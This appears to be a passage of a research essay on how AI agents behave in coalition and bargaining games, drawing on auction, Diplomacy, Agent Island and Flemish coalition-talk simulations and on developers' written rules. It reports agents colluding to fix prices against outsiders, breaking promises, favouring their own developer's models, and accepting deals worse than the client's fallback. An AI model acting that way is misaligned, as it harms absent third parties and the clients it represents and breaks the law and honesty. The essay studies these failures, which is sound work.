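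Some agents colluded with the other side of the market. Each trade took place halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask, so when Claude Opus 4 asked 40 and got a buyer to bid 64, they traded at 52. The high bid and low ask made the two likely to match with each other, ahead of their rivals, at a price they had chosen in advance. Ana and Ben do much the same when they agree on a split that leaves Cleo with nothing. But in most private bargaining, a buyer and seller do nothing wrong by settling on a price, so these cases are harder to judge than agreements among sellers.

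The rates are rough because they rely on the judgement of a single model, o3, which was also one of the players. They measure what agents wrote and did, not how much the outsiders lost. The models tested were released in 2025, before Anthropic published its January 2026 constitution.

The prompt may also have contributed, because it described the agent as solely an execution algorithm and assigned risk checks to another system. That resembles the programmers' narrow roles in the sepsis task, and an agent might have treated the law as outside its job. The post does not settle whether a sentence forbidding agents to coordinate prices would have stopped them. Testing this would be easy and useful, since a single sentence changed how much agents deceived each other in *Cooperate to Compete*.

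Unlike the sellers, simulated political negotiators apparently need extra training to pursue their side's interest. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the coalition talks after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They argue that training on human feedback makes models too neutral and agreeable to defend a party's position for long, and that prompting a model to play a partisan is not enough.

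They therefore trained Gemma 3 27B further on the parties' manifestos. For each policy, a model wrote a question from a citizen, a reply that defended the party's position, and a reply to be avoided. The second reply was well written but either argued from an opposing ideology or refused to take a side. One stage of training taught the model to imitate the partisan replies. The next, called direct preference optimisation, increased the quantity

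β [ log(p(partisan) / p₀(partisan)) − log(p(other) / p₀(other)) ],

where p is the probability that the model gives a reply, p₀ is its probability before this stage, and β, here 0.1, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The model thus became more likely to defend the party and less likely to sit on the fence. During the talks, software also gave each agent relevant passages from its manifesto.

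Van Mulders and colleagues take most of their evidence for the pull towards neutrality from earlier studies, but report one observation of their own. The largest party leads the talks and drafts the agreement. In their first tests, a model that had not been trained on the party's positions favoured moderate parties when it played this role, even though it had information about each party's voting power. A version with that training gave more weight to voting power. This fits their argument, although a drafter prompted to act as a neutral broker might also favour moderates because they are easier to satisfy.

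Training seems to have had opposite effects in the two cases, with one group of agents too ready to take sides and the other too reluctant. The difference may come mainly from the subject. Developers deliberately train assistants to be even-handed about politics, whereas few people would object to an assistant that tries to sell at a good price. If the subject does explain the difference, training for neutrality affects how agents handle political opinions and won't make them fair to a third party in a dispute over money. This explanation is a guess, because neither study compared an assistant with the same model before alignment training.

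### Five kinds of conduct

The next table lists the rules, training and tests that might cover each of the main kinds of conduct in coalition games. The training column is partly inference, because the companies don't publish the details.

| Conduct | Closest written rule | Likely training signal | Existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding a third party | Consider those affected | Weak, because an absent party's loss rarely affects the rating | Ali's voting games, which set no standard for what is fair |
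| Keeping promises to allies | Honesty, professional norms | Ratings for honesty, mostly towards users | Counts of broken promises in Diplomacy and *Cooperate to Compete* |
| Using a deciding vote | Consider foreseeable consequences | None that is obvious | Jury votes in *Agent Island*, which have no right answer |
| Colluding against outsiders | Obey the law, avoid harm | Refusing illegal requests from users | The simulated auction |
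| Refusing a bad deal | Faithfulness to the client | Rewards for completing tasks correctly | Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, TERMS-Bench |

It is hard to write a rule about exclusion because it is often legitimate. Every parliamentary majority leaves somebody out. If Ana and Ben split the 100 dollars, Cleo gets nothing, but she is no worse off than before. In Ali's games under majority rule, the party left out ended up with less than its fallback, which is closer to what most people would call harm. A developer could use this distinction to set a default that lets the agent leave someone out of a gain but requires it to check with its client before joining a deal that imposes a loss.

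Honesty rules out only some broken promises. If Ana's agent promises Ben its vote while planning to side with Cleo, it is lying. If it means the promise but changes its mind when Cleo offers more, it was truthful at the time, and the duty to keep the promise has to come from another rule, such as the professional norms in OpenAI's Spec. The rates of broken promises in Diplomacy don't distinguish between these cases, so we can't tell from them which rule the models failed to follow.

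It may also be unclear whether a promise is Ana's or only her agent's. She may never have authorised the agent to promise Ben anything, and she may tell it to take Cleo's offer. The chain of command favours obeying her unless a higher rule forbids it. The agent could avoid much of this trouble by promising only what Ana has approved, or by telling Ben that she has the final word.

When an agent casts a deciding vote, its client can no longer win, so the instruction "get the best result for the client" gives it no guidance. The agent could ask the client, which would respect human agency, but an agent that acts alone has to choose by some standard of its own. The jurors in *Agent Island* gave extra support to finalists from their own developer. Using a client's vote this way would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which mentions a commitment to optimise replies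 for the user's benefit and not for revenue. However, a rule against such favouritism might have little effect, because jurors who see only random labels may not know that they are favouring a model from their own developer.

The written rules against collusion are firmest when it is illegal. OpenAI's root rules, which no user can override, tell models to avoid behaviour that could violate laws, and Mowshowitz reports that the new edition puts more emphasis on this. But training a model to refuse when a user asks how to fix prices may not stop it from fixing them itself when the user has only asked for profit. Anthropic's higher standard for unrequested actions applies here, because nobody asked the sellers in the auction to form a cartel. An alliance that harms outsiders legally, as in most coalition games, is not so clearly prohibited.

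Refusing a bad deal is the easiest of the five to train for and test. Nobody except perhaps the counterparty wants an agent to accept less than its client's fallback, and a program can detect this by comparing two numbers. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning still often closed such deals in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations. Rewarding agents for reaching agreement would make the problem worse, so training should also include cases where the right result is no deal.

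### General values and loyalty to the client

Developers might reply that they don't need a rule for each kind of conduct. People who have never read a rule about coalitions still know that they shouldn't cheat an ally. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that it cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about whether Claude knows how to act ethically in a specific context. If alignment training selects a character, as Marks and colleagues suggest, then an honest character should be honest with Ben as well as with Ana.

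Some evidence supports this. Claude Opus 4 reportedly refused to betray anyone in the public Diplomacy games, although no one had trained it for Diplomacy, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the cooperative choice in 98 per cent of GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas. But Claude Opus 4 received high illegality scores in about a third of its auctions. Both behaviours could come from a tendency to cooperate with whoever is in the conversation, which helps allies and hurts outsiders. The gap between single agents and teams is further evidence that values can fail to carry over to a new setting, even when all the agents have the same goal.

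Others would reply that an agent should put its own client first. A union negotiator who gives away her members' wages to be fair to the employer is bad at her job. GPT-4o's generosity in the chip-trading game would have cost a real client money. OpenAI makes a related argument that its models should not choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging what is moral on everyone's behalf.

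The two replies conflict less than they seem to. An agent can argue hard for Ana, keep her limit secret and refuse to volunteer concessions without saying anything false to Ben. Similarly, the contractor in Anthropic's analogy builds the client's house but follows the safety codes. Bluffing is a harder case. If Ana would accept 40 dollars and her agent tells Ben she can't go below 50, the statement is false, though many human negotiators would call it normal. Developers could settle the matter by letting an agent withhold its limit but not misstate it.

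Loyalty is also easier to defend when everybody has a representative. A lawyer can fight for one side because the other side has a lawyer too, and a judge enforces the rules. The buyers in a rigged market may have no agent in the sellers' conversation and may not know about it. Two loyal agents can then agree on a deal that is honest between themselves and good for both clients, while the buyers who pay for it have no chance to object.
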